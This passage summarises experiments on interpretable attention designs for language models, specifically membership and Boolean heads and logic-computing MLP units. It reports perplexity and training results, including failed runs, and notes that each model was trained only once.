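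Changing half of the heads did little or no harm in the two cases shown, but it left half of the attention as opaque as before. Making every head a membership head raised perplexity by 34–92%. Models with three-quarters membership heads and one-quarter ordinary heads failed to train with either 4 or 12 layers. In the failed 12-layer run, many membership channels in the lower layers were stuck at 0 or 1, and the three ordinary heads compensated by writing vectors 100 to 200 times as large. Models with Boolean heads in the same proportion trained normally.

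Oskin also combined Boolean attention with an MLP in which some units compute explicit logical operations. Only 30–35% of the attention channels in these models were selective, and in the lower layers most channels hardly varied with the text. After one pass through the training data, two of these models had LAMBADA perplexities of 115.7 and 109.9, close to the ordinary model's 109.4. After a second pass, their perplexities fell to 98.2 and 94.6, but the ordinary model's fell further, to 78.1.

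Oskin calls the overall result parity, because he trained each model only once and the differences in accuracy are small. The perplexities are less favourable, since the gap grew with training. Repeated runs and larger models would show whether that growth is real, and Oskin says it is an open question whether the readable structure survives beyond a billion parameters.
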